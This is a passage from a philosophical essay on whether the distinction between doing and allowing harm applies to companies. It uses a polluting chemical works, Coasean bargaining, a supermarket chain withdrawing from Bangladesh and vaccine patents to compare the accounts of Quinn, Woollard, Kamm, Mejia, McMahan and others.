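Total effects favour the gift over the filter, although the town still bears its £4m loss. A consequentialist assesses the two separately, rather than treating the gift as making up for the discharge. The gift would be worth making even if the works did not pollute, and giving nothing away would not make the filter worth £6m. If the filter still cost £1m, a consequentialist would want both.

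The townspeople may reply that they never agreed to this. A consequentialist can answer that people who did not know which town they would live in would want firms to spend money where it does the most good, since that would improve everyone's prospects. This may be a good argument for a general policy from which everyone has a fair chance of gaining. It is less persuasive to people who live below the works and lose every year, because they never had that chance and the people who gain live somewhere else.

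Compensation would meet much of the complaint. For £5.5m, less than the price of the filter, the works could make the gift and pay the town for its loss. If the townspeople accepted the money, defenders of the negative-duties view should not object. But this choice has the same total in the table as the gift alone, because compensation only moves £4m from the works to the town. Consequentialists can say that a pound matters more to a poor household than to a rich shareholder, or that firms which must pay for damage will do less of it. These are good reasons for compensation. But if further gifts did as much good per pound as the first, the £4m would do more than £13m of good elsewhere, and total effects would favour giving it away. The negative-duties view rules this out because the works owes that money to the town.

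Philosophers have asked a similar question about people who fly and then pay for an equal cut in emissions. In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome argues that someone who fully offsets her emissions does no injustice by emitting, because she adds no greenhouse gas to the atmosphere overall. He also thinks she could probably do more good by spending the money in other ways, which suggests that her reason for offsetting is to avoid harming people rather than simply to do good. Tyler John, Amanda Askell and Hayden Wilkinson reply in *The Moral Inefficacy of Carbon Offsetting* (2024) that standard offsets neither reverse the harm of the original emissions nor benefit the same group of people. They add that if offsetting still makes emissions permissible, it is hard to explain why it could not also make much worse wrongs permissible.

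Whoever is right about carbon, the £1.5m gift is not an offset in Broome's sense, because the river stays as dirty as before. The works would come closer to offsetting its discharge if it paid a farm upstream to stop an equal discharge, so that the water reaching the town was as clean as if the works had discharged nothing. The townspeople would then have little to complain about. A consequentialist would choose this only if it did more good than spending the same money elsewhere.

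A case from Jason Hanna supports the idea that people have a special claim on someone who has endangered them. One morning a woman poisons a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. She can warn him in time or save five strangers from drowning, but not both. Hanna thinks she must warn the man. A consequentialist would save the five, other things being equal. Ingmar Persson finds an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own wrongs than about equally serious wrongs committed by others. But the man has a complaint against her that the strangers do not, and she can care about his complaint without caring about keeping her own record clean. His claim does have limits. If a million people were drowning, most of us would want her to save them.

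### Whether harmful firms do more good

If firms may do good instead of avoiding harm, it matters how they use this freedom. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, studied whether companies do good to offset the bad they do. They used ratings of nearly 3,000 listed American companies between 1991 and 2005. Each year the raters marked about 80 items as present or absent for each company, including strengths such as generous giving and concerns such as hazardous waste. Kotchen and Moon added up strengths and concerns separately and tested whether more concerns in one year went with more strengths in the next.

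When a company's score for concerns rose by one standard deviation, its score for strengths was about 0.10 standard deviations higher the following year. This estimate compares each company with itself at other times and allows for its size, debts and profitability. The link also held within some categories, most strongly for the environment. Companies with more concerns about their governance, such as high executive pay, did not improve their governance but gained strengths in most other categories.

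Kotchen and Moon describe the relationship as causal. Comparing each company with itself over time rules out lasting differences between companies as an explanation, but not everything that changes over time. If journalists start to cover a company more, for example, raters may learn about more of its faults and more of its charities. The effect is also small. The scores give every item the same weight, so a volunteer programme counts as one strength and a hazardous waste problem as one concern, however much good or harm each does. This means the scores cannot show whether the good outweighs the harm. They also don't show who benefits, since a company with a pollution problem may clean up the river or plant trees in another country.

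Doing good may also lead to harm. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 workers and found that when they introduced socially responsible activities, 20% more of the workers shirked their main task. They attribute this to *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something good feel freer to misbehave. The misbehaviour hurt the employer rather than third parties, so the study is only indirect evidence about whether managers would pollute a river.

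A good reputation can also reduce the penalties for misconduct. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) examined American penalties for bribing foreign officials. Companies with better ratings for social responsibility paid about $2m less in fines, although their ratings were unrelated to the kind of bribe or to how far they cooperated, which should have determined the penalty. Hong and Liskovich think the companies' good name probably swayed prosecutors. If the £1.5m gift made the river's inspectors similarly lenient, a consequentialist would have to subtract the harm from the extra pollution from the £5m of good.

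## Does the distinction fit firms as it fits persons?

Philosophers who defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm usually have individuals in mind, and appeal to what it means to have a body, to live one's own life or to hold oneself responsible. A firm has no body, and it isn't obvious that it has a life to live. So consequentialists might be right that the distinction doesn't matter in itself for firms, even if it does for people.

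The distinction means that other people need very strong reasons to harm an individual, and that she may sometimes decline to help them. Most people want both this protection and this permission, since anyone can become a victim or a bystander. In the case of the works, the townspeople want the protection and the company wants the permission, so a defence of the distinction might justify protecting the townspeople without justifying the company's refusal to help.

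### What the victim can claim

Foot connected the distinction to two kinds of rights, negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, which match the two kinds of duty. She held that interfering with someone usually needs more justification than withholding goods or services. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reasoned that interfering means breaking into an existing course of events and starting a new one, so anyone who violates a right against interference must be doing harm and not merely allowing it. None of this depends on who interferes, so the townspeople's right to be left alone is no weaker against a company than against a neighbour. But Foot did little to explain why rights against interference are stronger, which a consequentialist will want to know.

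Quinn tried to explain why harming is harder to justify than not helping. He imagined a person trapped on a road that rescuers need to drive along to save others. If harming were no harder to justify, the rescuers could run him over whenever the others stood to gain more than he stood to lose. They would have to spare him only if he stood to lose more, and his refusal would make no difference. Quinn concluded that the man's body would then not really be his and would seem "to belong to the human community".

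This argument works as well against companies as against rescuers. If the works could make people ill whenever its customers gained more than the sick people lost, the sick people's bodies would be at the customers' disposal. The argument applies less clearly to other kinds of damage. Part of the £4m might be illness, and part might be lost income from fishing in a river that nobody owns. Quinn thought that owning something means having a say over it that can override other people's greater needs, but a fisherman hardly has the same say over a river as over his own lungs. The duty not to harm is probably stricter when a firm damages people's health than when it damages their trade.

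Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn hasn't shown why negative rights in particular should come first. People's wishes about their bodies conflict (Susan wants to marry Paul, who doesn't want to marry her), so some of them must take priority. She says the rationale for giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would be no worse than Quinn's.

The philosopher Fiona Woollard has tried to fill this gap. She argues that nothing can really belong to a person unless he has protection against two kinds of imposition. In a *causal imposition*, someone else's behaviour leads through a complete sequence of events to an unwanted effect on what belongs to him. In a *normative imposition*, he has to use his body or belongings for someone else because that person needs them. If nobody were allowed to damage a man's kidneys, but he had to give one up whenever a stranger needed it, his kidneys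 would not be his in any serious sense. So Woollard defends both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

The constraint against harming protects the townspeople, who have bodies and homes whoever owns the works. The permission not to help would protect the works, which has no body but does have tankers and money. Woollard's argument covers belongings as well as bodies, but anyone who uses it on the company's behalf has to show that a company's belongings need as much protection from other people's needs as a person's do.

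Kamm points out that when an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help, and the alternative is to interfere with the agent. She thinks these features matter because people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of an agent's current efforts than to what they could have only through them. The town had a clean river before the works did anything, but after the flood it can have clean water only if the works makes an effort. This is as true of a company as of a person. It also helps explain why closing the works would differ from polluting, since the shops would lose £3m of trade that they had only because the works kept paying wages. Kamm's point about interference gives the company a weaker defence, because making it send out tankers may not interfere much with anybody, whereas making a man risk his life in a flood interferes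 with him a great deal.

### Responsibility and attention

Samuel Scheffler starts from responsibility instead of ownership. He argues that anyone who accepts a moral requirement sees herself as in charge of her own conduct. Controlling her conduct is something she does, not something she merely allows, so she already attaches special importance to what she does. If morality required people only to bring about the best available outcome, they would have to regard themselves and others purely as instruments. Scheffler thinks they could not keep seeing people this way, because people who hold one another to requirements also blame one another, and whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming her would do any good.

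This argument applies to the company if List and Pettit are right that a company can control its conduct in light of reasons, and it applies to the managers either way. A manager who saw her own plant's discharge and the leak from the abandoned mine upstream as two problems of the same kind, to rank by cost, would no longer be treating the discharge as something her company must answer for. But Scheffler argues only that responsible agents need some such distinction, so a company could take special responsibility for its own pollution and still have extensive duties to help.

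A more modest defence concerns the limits of human attention. Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, begins with the duty to watch out for harm when deciding what to do. A driver, for example, must look for pedestrians before backing out of a driveway. But nobody can check every possible result of an action. Woollard compares this to picking out every common English word with *w* as its fourth letter, since even someone who knows all the words will miss some.

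Woollard argues that harm one would do is easier to notice than harm one would merely allow, because it would happen if one went ahead and would not happen otherwise. Suppose a runner will knock a car without brakes off a cliff if he keeps to his path. If he fails to think of this, he has probably been careless, but someone who fails to think of a harm he could prevent often has not been. She shows that this holds even on Bennett's definition of the distinction, which most philosophers regard as morally trivial. She limits the claim to harmful side effects, since people can hardly overlook harms they intend.

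A company can extend its attention in ways that a person cannot. It can hire people to study a river, keep records for decades and take a month over a decision. It therefore has less excuse for overlooking either the harm it does or nearby trouble that it did not cause. Once someone tells it that local wells are foul, it cannot use limited attention as an excuse.

### Companies' freedom and their owners' lives

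So the reasons on the victim's side seem to apply in full to firms, while the reasons for letting an agent stand aside look weaker. Bilchitz similarly thinks that a person's autonomy is a strong reason to limit what she must do for others, but that a company's is "less weighty", because a company has an interest in autonomy only through its relationship with individuals. A company's autonomy still counts for something. Nobody could object much if a company had to consider buying from local suppliers. But Bilchitz says that if Roche had to give away all its drugs worldwide, that would in effect nationalise it, and people who want drug companies to be private must leave them some room to make money.

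A defender of companies can reply that their owners are persons with projects. Hussain (2012), in *Corporations, Profit Maximization and the Personal Sphere*, is the best source for this reply, although he was arguing against a duty to maximise profits. The economist Michael Jensen had claimed that firms must maximise their long-term market value because this makes society as well off as possible. Hussain objects that it would then be wrong for the Metropolitan Museum of Art to let everyone in free, as it does in his example, because many visitors would pay. It would also be wrong for an invented bank in West Philadelphia to accept lower profits to help more people from minorities buy homes, even though all its shareholders and staff agree to this.

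According to Hussain, neither does wrong because morality leaves people a *personal sphere*, in which they may pursue their own goals even when something else would do more good. He thinks Jensen overlooks this by treating a company like a government agency. Companies are "human enterprises", so assigning a task to a company means assigning it to the people who take part in it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every company must always serve the general welfare. It gives less support to a company that wants to keep its water, because Hussain's bank uses its freedom to help people, and because on most accounts the personal sphere has limits. On Scheffler's account, for example, people may give their own interests extra weight. Hussain illustrates this with a factor of 1,000, so a student could go to college instead of digging wells in Africa unless the wells would benefit others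 more than 1,000 times as much as the degree would benefit him.

Suppose that 100,000 people own equal shares in the works. The water then costs each of them £2. Dividing the bill does not reduce the total, and if money were all that mattered, each owner could still multiply his £2 by 1,000. But people get a personal sphere because they have friends, children and plans that they would otherwise have to neglect, and hardly anyone has to give up a plan because they are £2 poorer.

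If the works instead belonged to a couple who had put their savings into it and spent their days there, their excuse would be much like an individual's. The company would be their project, and a smaller works might not survive a bill of £0.2m. So the excuse for not helping weakens as a company grows and its owners become more numerous and less involved, rather than disappearing as soon as people form a company. Even small losses can add up, though. Someone with shares in 50 companies, each of which carried out ten such rescues a year, would lose £2 each time, or £1,000 a year.

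Employees have lives of their own too, and ordering them to drive tankers all night would interfere with those lives more than losing £2 would interfere with a shareholder's. That is a reason to ask for volunteers and pay them well, which the works can afford.

### The comparison with governments

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defended a more radical view of governments in a 2005 article on the death penalty. They argued that if executions deterred enough murders, a state might have a duty to carry them out, and that it could not escape this duty by saying that it would be killing the prisoners but only allowing the murders. In their view, a government must choose some policy towards a danger, and a policy that leaves people exposed to it is as much the government's choice as one that protects them. They also doubted that governments have the kind of personal point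 of view that might entitle an individual to refuse to kill even when killing would prevent more deaths.

Companies resemble governments in some of these ways. A board votes on policies and records its reasons, so if it leaves the town without water, it may well have done so deliberately. A manager also has little room at work to act on her own interests. She may spend her own Saturday learning the piano while people elsewhere go hungry, but she can't use her love of the piano to justify withholding the company's water.

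But choosing not to help is not the same as doing harm. A man who thinks carefully about a famine appeal and then throws it away has made a choice, but he has not starved anyone. Sunstein and Vermeule's argument is plausible because a government makes the rules for everyone on its territory and has taken on the job of protecting them, whereas the works does neither for the town.

The argument does not remove the victim's claim, even against a government. If a state were permitted to kill a person whenever enough others would benefit, his body would belong to the community in the way Quinn described. Officials and the managers of the works lack a personal stake, which makes it harder for them to justify doing nothing but gives them no extra permission to harm anyone.

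### Acting for owners

The manager's position also gives a different reason to distinguish harming from not helping. The company's money is not hers to give away, just as it is not hers to spend on her own projects. She acts for other people, and some of their duties may remain with them rather than pass to her.

Rodin (2005), in *The Ownership Model of Business Ethics*, distinguishes *minimal* obligations, which come from justice and rights, from *maximal* ones, which include duties of aid, beneficence and the virtues. Everyone has minimal obligations, whatever their arrangements with one another. But arrangements like the one between owners and managers can affect maximal obligations, so owners may have some that their managers lack. On this view, the manager of the works would have to deal with the discharge whoever employed her, while a duty to help the town might rest with the shareholders.

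Rodin does not intend this to excuse anyone, since he wants managers to answer to owners for the moral character of a company's activities as well as its profits. But in practice, a hundred thousand shareholders cannot arrange a delivery of water by tonight, so if the duty rests only with them, the town will probably go without water.

In *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy* (2019), the business ethicist Santiago Mejia deals with this difficulty by asking which duties pass from owners to managers. He proposes two tests. The duty must be one that the owners would have if they ran the business themselves, and one that they would want the manager to fulfil for them if they lived up to morality. A duty can meet the second test even if the actual shareholders are greedy.

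Duties that leave no choice about whether or how to comply always pass these tests. Mejia borrows Denis Arnold's example of the oil company Texaco's operations in Ecuador, where villagers reported cattle with rotted stomachs and many communities' drinking water contained high levels of carcinogens. Arnold says Texaco complied with the law. But no decent shareholder running the company himself would have felt entitled to profits made this way, so his manager was not entitled to make them for him.

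Mejia does not think a duty not to harm covers everything managers owe. Taken strictly, it would forbid them from beating a rival or moving a plant, because either can do a great deal of harm. It also leaves out some wrongs, such as breaking a promise when nobody ends up worse off.

Charity usually fails the second test. One shareholder may want to help children and another the elderly, while a third may be too poor to give anything. If the manager gives their money to the town library, she decides for all of them, when she could pay it out to them and let each decide. This supports Friedman's complaint about managers who are generous with other people's money. But she may give it if the shareholders have agreed. Mejia thinks people agree tacitly when they buy shares in a company like the American retailer Target, which has a well-advertised policy of giving away 5% of its profits.

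### Help that only the company can give

Mejia limits the complaint to some kinds of help. In *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?* (2020), he distinguishes two kinds of freedom that business ethicists had treated as one: *discretion*, the freedom to decide whether to help on a particular occasion, and *latitude*, the freedom to decide whom to help, how and when. People who give to charity have both, while someone who finds a child drowning in a pond has neither.

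He then describes an earthquake after which thousands of people need blood transfusions. Only one highly profitable multinational can reach them, through a network of medical workers who know the difficult terrain, and it can do so at little cost or risk. A shareholder could donate a pint of blood but could not get it to a patient in time. Shareholders who took morality seriously would therefore want the firm's manager to act. In Mejia's view, she must send the blood *because* she is acting for them, whereas many business ethicists had assumed that doing so would mean setting aside her duty to shareholders.

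Other duties allow discretion but little latitude. For example, a manager may have reason to give a trusted supplier more time when its warehouse floods, though not on every occasion. A rescue falls into this class if it is burdensome or risky, if the need is less grave, or if others are better placed to help. Long-term commitments also count as a burden, so Merck's open-ended promise to provide its river blindness drug would probably qualify. Mejia thinks such duties pass to the manager because shareholders could fulfil them only by organising themselves, which they hired a manager to avoid.

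But then the manager has to exercise discretion in a way that reflects the owners' inclinations. She could ask them to approve general policies, though they may disagree or not bother to answer. She could try to imagine what they would want, though she would probably assume they are much like her. Mejia also suggests favouring help that fits the company's strategy, since nearly all shareholders want it to succeed. This is a reasonable way to choose between equally urgent needs, and he accepts that a grave enough need can override it. If used more freely, it would give the lowest priority to people who will never be customers.

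The Covid-19 pandemic led Mejia to add a fourth kind of duty. In *The Peculiar Nature of the Duty to Help During a Pandemic*, he argues that almost everyone who could help had to do so, because society could no longer meet its members' needs in the usual ways. They had no discretion about whether to help, but they had wide latitude about how, because people needed so many things. He thinks managers should have left it to shareholders to donate money, and used abilities that shareholders lacked. A distillery could make hand sanitiser, for instance, and a telecommunications company could connect people stuck at home.

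The table applies Mejia's classification to the works.

| Duty | Free to decline this time? | Free to choose whom, how or when? | Example | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Yes | Yes | Money for the town library | Shareholders, unless they have agreed otherwise |
| Strict rescue | No | No | Water when the works is the only supplier | Manager |
| Narrow duty with discretion | Yes | Hardly | Lending pumps that the town could hire elsewhere | Manager, using her judgement |
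| Help in a pandemic | No | Yes | Making disinfectant or delivering supplies | Manager |

Mejia's argument about the pandemic may support a broader duty than he intends. He bases the duty on widespread, urgent need and the failure of the usual ways of meeting it. In some poor countries both conditions hold for decades. If companies there must always help but may choose how, they have something close to the standing duty that Bilchitz defends. Mejia could answer that a pandemic is temporary, but it is hard to see why a longer emergency should weaken people's claim to help.

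Mejia infers from his 2019 argument that companies, if they are moral agents at all, have fewer duties than human beings. This is compatible with the suggestion that companies have less excuse for not helping, although the two claims sound opposed. A manager can leave charity to shareholders because they can do it themselves, and perhaps better. When only the company can help, leaving it to shareholders means that nobody helps, and they can seldom claim that the cost would disrupt their lives. The fact that managers act for owners is therefore a good reason to treat the filter differently from a gift to the library, but not to treat it differently from the water.

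The argument about charity also depends on managers acting for shareholders. Many scholars of company law deny that shareholders own the company, and some hold that managers owe their loyalty to the company itself or to everyone with a stake in it. If they are right, a shareholder has less reason to complain that a gift to the library took away his choice about how to use his own money. The case for the filter and the water would hardly change, because the shareholders were never free to refuse either.

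## Where harming ends and failing to help begins

Treating the filter differently from the water makes sense only if the works harms the town with its discharge but merely fails to help it by keeping the water. The economist Ronald Coase thought even the claim about the discharge was too simple. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) considers businesses that damage their neighbours' property, such as a factory whose smoke drifts over nearby houses. Economists usually wanted the factory to pay for the damage, pay a tax on its smoke or stay out of residential areas. Coase objected that stopping the smoke would harm the factory. Since either the factory or its neighbours must lose, he thought we should ask which should be allowed to harm the other, and try to avoid the more serious harm.

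### One filter, two possible rights

Suppose the town has a right to clean water. The works will spend £1m on the filter, because that is cheaper than paying for £4m of damage. Now suppose the works has a right to discharge. The filter is worth £4m to the townspeople, so they will offer the works between £1m and £4m to fit it, and the works will accept. The works therefore fits the filter whoever holds the right. If the filter cost £6m, the works would not fit it in either case. If the works held the right, the town would not pay £6m to avoid £4m of damage. If the town held the right, the works would offer it between £4m and £6m to put up with the damage.

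Coase gives the example of a rancher whose third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher must pay for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it still costs him the $3 he turns down. Under either rule, he will keep the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him.

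Economists call the general result the Coase theorem, which Medema (2020) states in two parts. If people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, resources will go to efficient uses whoever holds the rights at the start. For them to go to the same uses in every case, people's preferences must also meet a technical condition, and their wealth must not limit how far they can express what things are worth to them. A poor town might not meet the last condition. If it has the right to clean water, it may refuse any offer below £4m, and the works will fit the £1m filter. But if the works has the right to discharge and the townspeople can raise only £0.5m, the river will stay dirty.

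Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this would cost the town and the works more than the £3m they could gain, whoever starts with the right will probably keep it.

Even when the filter will be installed whoever has the right, the parties will care who pays. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard made this objection in Mises Daily, adding that economists who are not involved may not mind. The works loses £1m if the town has the right, but can make a profit of up to £3m by agreeing to stop if it has the right itself. That payment looks like a ransom if the works is harming the town, and like an ordinary purchase if the works is entitled to use the river as a drain, and we can't decide which description is correct on grounds of efficiency.

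### Who causes the damage?

Coase didn't think we could use causation to separate harming from failing to help, either. He discussed *Sturges v Bridgman*, an 1879 case about a London confectioner who pounded his ingredients with heavy machinery, some of it in the same place for more than sixty years. A doctor moved in behind him and, eight years later, built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise stopped the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the machinery would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had built his room somewhere else.

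In another case of the same period, *Bryant v Lefever*, a man's neighbours raised their wall and stacked timber on their roof. This blocked the air around his chimneys, so smoke filled his rooms whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and one judge said the man had caused the nuisance himself by lighting the fires. Coase thought both sides had caused it, because the wall and the fires were each necessary for it.

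Coase is right if a cause is anything without which the damage would not have happened. But in that sense a pedestrian helps to cause an accident by crossing the road, and the town helps to cause its own losses by being downstream. This sense of "cause" is too weak to settle who harms whom.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein looked for a stronger sense of causing harm. In 1973 he argued that causing another person harm is enough to make someone liable unless he has a good defense. *Causation and Justice* (Kelley, 1978) sets out the four forms of causing harm in this theory: A hits B, A frightens B, A compels B to hit C, or A creates a dangerous condition that leads to one of these. The discharge fits this list well enough, since chemicals flow from the works into the town's water and nothing flows back. A town that makes the works stop costs it money, but it does not hit or frighten anyone.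 Neither does a rival that wins customers with lower prices, or a company that keeps its water.

Epstein held that failing to act is never a cause. He thought causal questions are about what did happen, not what would have happened otherwise. Kelley objects that people often call omissions causes, as when they say the flowers died because the gardener failed to water them. He also finds Epstein himself relying on claims about what would have happened. In one of Epstein's examples, somebody leaves a vase on the edge of a high shelf, and another person picks it up and throws it at a man's head. Epstein says the person who left it there is not liable, because the thrower could have done the same damage if the vase had been in a safe place. Kelley adds that nobody can simply see causation. We see a punch and then a bleeding nose, and when we say the punch caused the bleeding, we may well mean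 that the nose would not have bled without it.

Epstein (2011), in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, still maintained that a rigorous idea of causation need not rest on such comparisons. But even if he is right, we cannot tell from causation alone who has a complaint. Reason (1999) quotes him as saying that "every transaction has innumerable consequences" for other people, good and bad. The magazine's own examples include a slammed car door and pink trim around a neighbour's windows. Somebody has to decide which of these effects people must put up with, and that means deciding what they have a right to. The judges in *Bryant v Lefever* could say that the man had caused the smoke in his own house only after holding that he had no right to a flow of air past his chimneys.

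A right often includes a baseline for what counts as interference. In *Private Nuisance Law*, Wright (2011) defends a theory based on everyone's equal freedom and cites an American rule that an interference with someone's land counts only if it would trouble a normal person, or property in normal condition and use. A brewery that needs exceptionally pure water might therefore have no complaint about a trace of salt, while people who fish in the river and drink from it would have a complaint about poison. Wright also rejects the idea that the law merely sets a price for damage. Courts can forbid a nuisance, so someone with a right to clean water may be able to refuse payment from the works.

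Rights and causation together give a clear answer about the river, but the confectioner's case is harder. The noise travels from his kitchen to the doctor's room, so on Epstein's theory he harms the doctor. But Weston (1994) explains in *The Metaphysics of Modern Tort Theory* that Epstein lets a defendant reply, for example, that the other person accepted the risk. The doctor arguably did so by building his consulting room next to a noisy kitchen, while the people who lived by the river before the works opened did not.

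### Which comparison?

If the choice of baseline were only a matter of wording, a clever company could always describe its harms as missing benefits. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose to save the 200. A second group had the same options, but the first was described as the certain death of 400, and only 22% chose it. Some critics infer that people think harming is worse than not helping only because they mind losses more than missed gains. A factory that calls its filter a gift would be taking advantage of the same tendency.

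Kamm replies with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to get an injection before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town. He will be too late unless he drives over someone who is blocking the road. All six stand to lose lives they now have, but he may not kill the one to save the five. She also argues that, however the case is described, the correct baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where something else would have caused the same harm. If the works had not intervened, the river would be clean, however long it has been dirty, so the filter is not a gift, whereas the wells would still be foul. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colombo answers that Kamm can be so sure of this only because she already accepts a particular account of doing harm. Colombo nevertheless thinks people's judgements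 may be reliable in ordinary cases, even if wording sways them in borderline ones.

A world in which the agent does not intervene is different from one in which he never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance. If the king had never been born, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, but the king still only lets him starve. Howard-Snyder's example is a Gestapo officer who tortures a man to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same if the officer is ill. The man would have died even without this officer, but the officer still kills him. Companies sometimes defend what they do by saying that a competitor would do it if they didn't. Another chemical company might foul the river if the works closed. That may affect how much good closing would do, but the works is still doing the damage.

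### Removing a safety net

Asking what would happen without intervention helps less when the agent has been protecting the victim. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts up a net and runs off to help others. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy seems to kill him. Now suppose a doctor connects a patient to a respirator just before five others arrive who will die without it. If she disconnects him to save them, she seems only to let him die, even though she, like the enemy, takes away something that would have kept a man alive.

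Jeff McMahan sorts such cases by who provided the protection, whether it needs more from that person, and whether it is already working. On his account, someone who removes protection merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him or is not yet working. Otherwise he does harm. The doctor therefore merely allows harm, because she provided the respirator and it needs her hospital's continued support. The enemy does harm because he did not provide the net.

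On this account, the works does harm if it levels an embankment that the town built. If the works built the embankment, the answer depends on the timing. An embankment stays up without further effort, so levelling it while it is holding back a flood is doing harm, but levelling it in a dry summer is merely allowing harm. This gives the works some freedom to change its mind about its own land, but that freedom seems too broad if the managers know that a flood will come next week.

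Samuel Rickless holds that everyone who removes a barrier merely allows harm. He thinks that when an enemy takes away the net that would have caught a falling man, the enemy's malice misleads us into saying that he kills the man. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless thinks we would say that he let the one man die. One objection is that someone who opens a gallows trap door under an innocent man also removes a barrier, yet obviously kills him. Rickless answers that the man was in no danger until the door opened, so whoever opened it started the harm. Jonathan Schaffer points out that the trigger in many guns also works by removing a barrier, and a similar answer might work there.

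Others put these cases in a class of their own. Matthew Hanser calls them preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is as serious as allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if what the victim needs does not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls them denying people resources, and thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource. He adds that the rules about this, unlike the rule against hitting people, do not come from rights that people have before there is any political order. Barry and Øverland say that someone enables harm if his action is relevant to it but no complete causal process runs from the action to the harm. Since they rank enabling between doing and allowing, they would ask the works to give up more to keep the embankment than to supply the water.

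### Leaving Bangladesh

Bilchitz imagines a supermarket chain that leaves Bangladesh to avoid complicity in child labour and unsafe buildings, putting thousands of people out of work. He says he has come across this reasoning in his dealings with businesses. The people who lose their jobs are much worse off than they were last month, but they may be no worse off than if the chain had never entered Bangladesh. Kamm's baseline does not settle the matter, because it is unclear whether not intervening would mean placing no more orders, which ends the jobs, or carrying on as usual, which preserves them.

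McMahan's questions are easier to answer. The chain provided the jobs, and they last only as long as it keeps spending money, so if it leaves, it merely allows people to become poor. Rickless would agree, and Hanser would regard leaving as about equally serious, because the money belongs to the chain. For Barry and Øverland, cancelling orders probably enables harm, whereas letting them run out without placing more may only allow it. Quinn and Bennett, who count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, would also have to decide whether the chain had removed something or just stopped supplying it.

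It would be strange if a company could turn a harm into a failure to help just by waiting for its contracts to expire. But how a company leaves matters for other reasons. Notice gives people time to look for work. A supplier may have bought materials and hired workers because the company promised to buy, and cancelling would then break that promise. If the company refuses to pay for goods that people have already made, it keeps money that belongs to them, and hardly anyone would call that merely ceasing to help.

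How people came to depend on the jobs also matters. Suppose the chain's factories took over farmland on which the workers' families had grown their food, and the chain paid too little for it. When the chain leaves, the workers have neither wages nor the land they had before it came. Looking only at the departure would miss the loss of the land. The chain owes them compensation for a harm, even if leaving is not in itself the harm.

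Without such a history, an orderly departure is closer to ending help than to doing harm. This supports Bilchitz's claim that a company with only negative duties could leave. Whether it may leave, all things considered, depends on what it would cost to stay and improve conditions, and on how badly people would suffer. Leaving may also do less for human rights than the chain hopes, because if another buyer takes over the orders, the same people will work in the same buildings and only the chain's own record will improve.

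### Keeping a secret and enforcing a patent

In *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, de los Reyes (2022) criticises the makers of the two mRNA Covid-19 vaccines, Moderna and the Pfizer–BioNTech partnership, for not sharing their know-how during the pandemic. Moderna had announced that it would not use its patents to stop others from copying its vaccine. De los Reyes considers this cynical because the company was still hiding a recipe it knew could save lives, leaving other manufacturers to work it out for themselves while people died. He compares the case to the one that led Dunfee to ask what drug companies owed AIDS patients.

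On all of these accounts, a company that keeps such a secret allows harm rather than doing it. It takes no protection away, and its patients are as well off as they would be if it did nothing. It may still be acting very badly. If it could teach other manufacturers at a moderate cost and save many thousands of lives, the case for a duty to do so is strong, but this is a duty to help, like the duty to send water to the town.

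It is less clear whether the company is harming people or failing to help them once it does more than keep quiet. Suppose a former engineer is about to teach the process to a factory in a poor country, and the company gets a court order to silence her. The company is then stopping help that would have come from someone else. Enforcing a patent is similar. Suppose a factory has worked out the process on its own and is ready to supply people who have no other vaccine. The factory would save them, but the company that holds the patent has a court shut it down.

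De los Reyes writes that the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property turns a national patent right into a "global blockade" on making lifesaving drugs. But a naval blockade keeps out other people's food, whereas a company enforcing its patent will say that it is only protecting its own invention. McMahan's question about who provided the protection is therefore hard to answer here, because the company provided the idea and the factory making the drug provided the workers, equipment and materials. If the company counts as the provider, it merely allows harm when it stops doses that nobody has received yet, but if the factory is the provider, the company does harm by stopping them.

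The company can add that without it there would be no vaccine, so its patent leaves nobody worse off than if the company had never existed. But the same comparison gave the wrong answer about the king and the torturer. A swimming instructor may not hold back a lifeguard from a drowning child, even if he taught her everything she knows. Having taught her does not give him the right to control every rescue she could make. De los Reyes also notes that American taxpayers spent $6 billion on the mRNA vaccines, which makes it harder for the companies to claim that they alone provided the protection.

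The table compares the accounts on the two disputed cases. Some of these philosophers did not discuss patents or departing companies, so the entries show what their general views seem to imply.

| Account | The chain cancels its orders | A company uses its patent to stop another maker |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn, Bennett | Doing harm, if the orders count as a barrier | Doing harm |
| McMahan | Allowing harm | Doing harm, unless the inventor counts as the provider |
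| Rickless | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |
| Hanser | As serious as allowing harm | Worse than allowing harm, unless the doses in some sense belong to the patent holder |
| Hall | Depends on whether suppliers have a right to the orders | Depends on whether the patent gives a moral right to exclude others |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling harm | Enabling harm |

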